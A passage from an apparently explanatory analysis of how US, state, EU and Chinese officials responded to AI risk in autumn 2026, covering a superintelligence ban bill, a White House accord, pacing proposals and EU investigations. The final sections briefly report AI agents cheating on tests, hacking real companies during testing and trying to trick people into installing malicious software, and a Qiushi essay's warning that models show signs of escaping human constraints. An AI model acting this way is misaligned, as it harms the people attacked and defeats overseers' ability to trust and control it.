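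In early September, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American proposal most directly concerned with extinction. It would forbid developers to create AI that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, and would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. It also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, which *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in Reason in November, argued would extend the ban well beyond future systems to existing ones. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

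A ban on "superintelligence" sounds simple to voters because nobody has built such a system. A law also has to stop the steps that lead to one, and some of those steps may be part of products people already use. Support for a ban might therefore fall if pollsters named those products.

President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and described efforts to limit it as part of a "sick conspiracy", according to Financial Express, and he argued that slowing down would let China get ahead. Nevertheless, on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that calls for internal and external safety reviews. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.

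Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. Good audits could catch faults like the summer's careless test environments, but they would not slow AI development, whose pace worried Amodei and the signatories of the employees' letter.

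The president could sign the accord and still call the risk of extinction a hoax, because the accord doesn't depend on believing in that risk. He also had reasons to act on AI, since 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling it.

State politicians had acted earlier. On 3 September, five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They wrote in a statement published by the New York State Assembly that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was advancing faster than governments could act. Two weeks later, a lawsuit in California accused leading companies of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down, so companies that did as the legislators asked might also be sued.

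Governor Gavin Newsom also changed direction. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. In September 2026 he signed an order to speed up new oversight standards and told state agencies to examine whether such a switch needed to be mandatory.

### Brussels and Beijing

In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too. She invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace of development. Her position was closer to Amodei's than to Trump's, although the EU was also preparing to invest billions of euros in computing power to catch up.

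According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over the hacking incidents during their tests. Since August 2026, the commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, European law would apply least during testing, when the July breach happened.

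The Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in November. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

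The essay in a party journal weakens the argument that China would never take such risks seriously, though it does not have the force of law. China's economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system. But Chinese officials can believe in the danger and still distrust American proposals. Financial Express reports that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States to lock in its lead.

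### What moved officials

Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the state legislators published their statement, several days before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have prompted either. Both came after the security breaches of July. The legislators cited as their reasons agents that cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

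Security incidents also explain the European investigations better than fear of extinction does. The case that they explain the White House accord is weaker. The accord's audits and controls would suit a security problem, but by the time Trump signed it, Coxon had resigned, Amodei had called for a slowdown and most of the public thought AI was moving too fast. Any of these could have influenced his decision, and Trump, who called the fears a hoax, was unlikely to say that they had changed his mind.

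Economic discontent had its clearest effect on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of them as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change of position didn't decide either race by itself. Their shift suggests that governors were paying attention to local anger about land, water and bills, which a campaign against superintelligence had not produced.

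Concern about extinction influenced what officials said more than what they required. It shaped the Sanders bill and the Qiushi essay, neither of which binds a company. But officials did not always separate extinction from security. The state legislators went from discussing hacked companies to unsolved alignment problems within a few sentences.

Few voters ranked AI highly as an issue, which gave officials room to choose. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that in such cases established institutions and organised interests largely determine policy, and the autumn fits that pattern. Voters almost always said no to data centres when they could decide directly. Polls also showed that the public wanted a slowdown on frontier models, but the result was a voluntary agreement that the companies were willing to sign.
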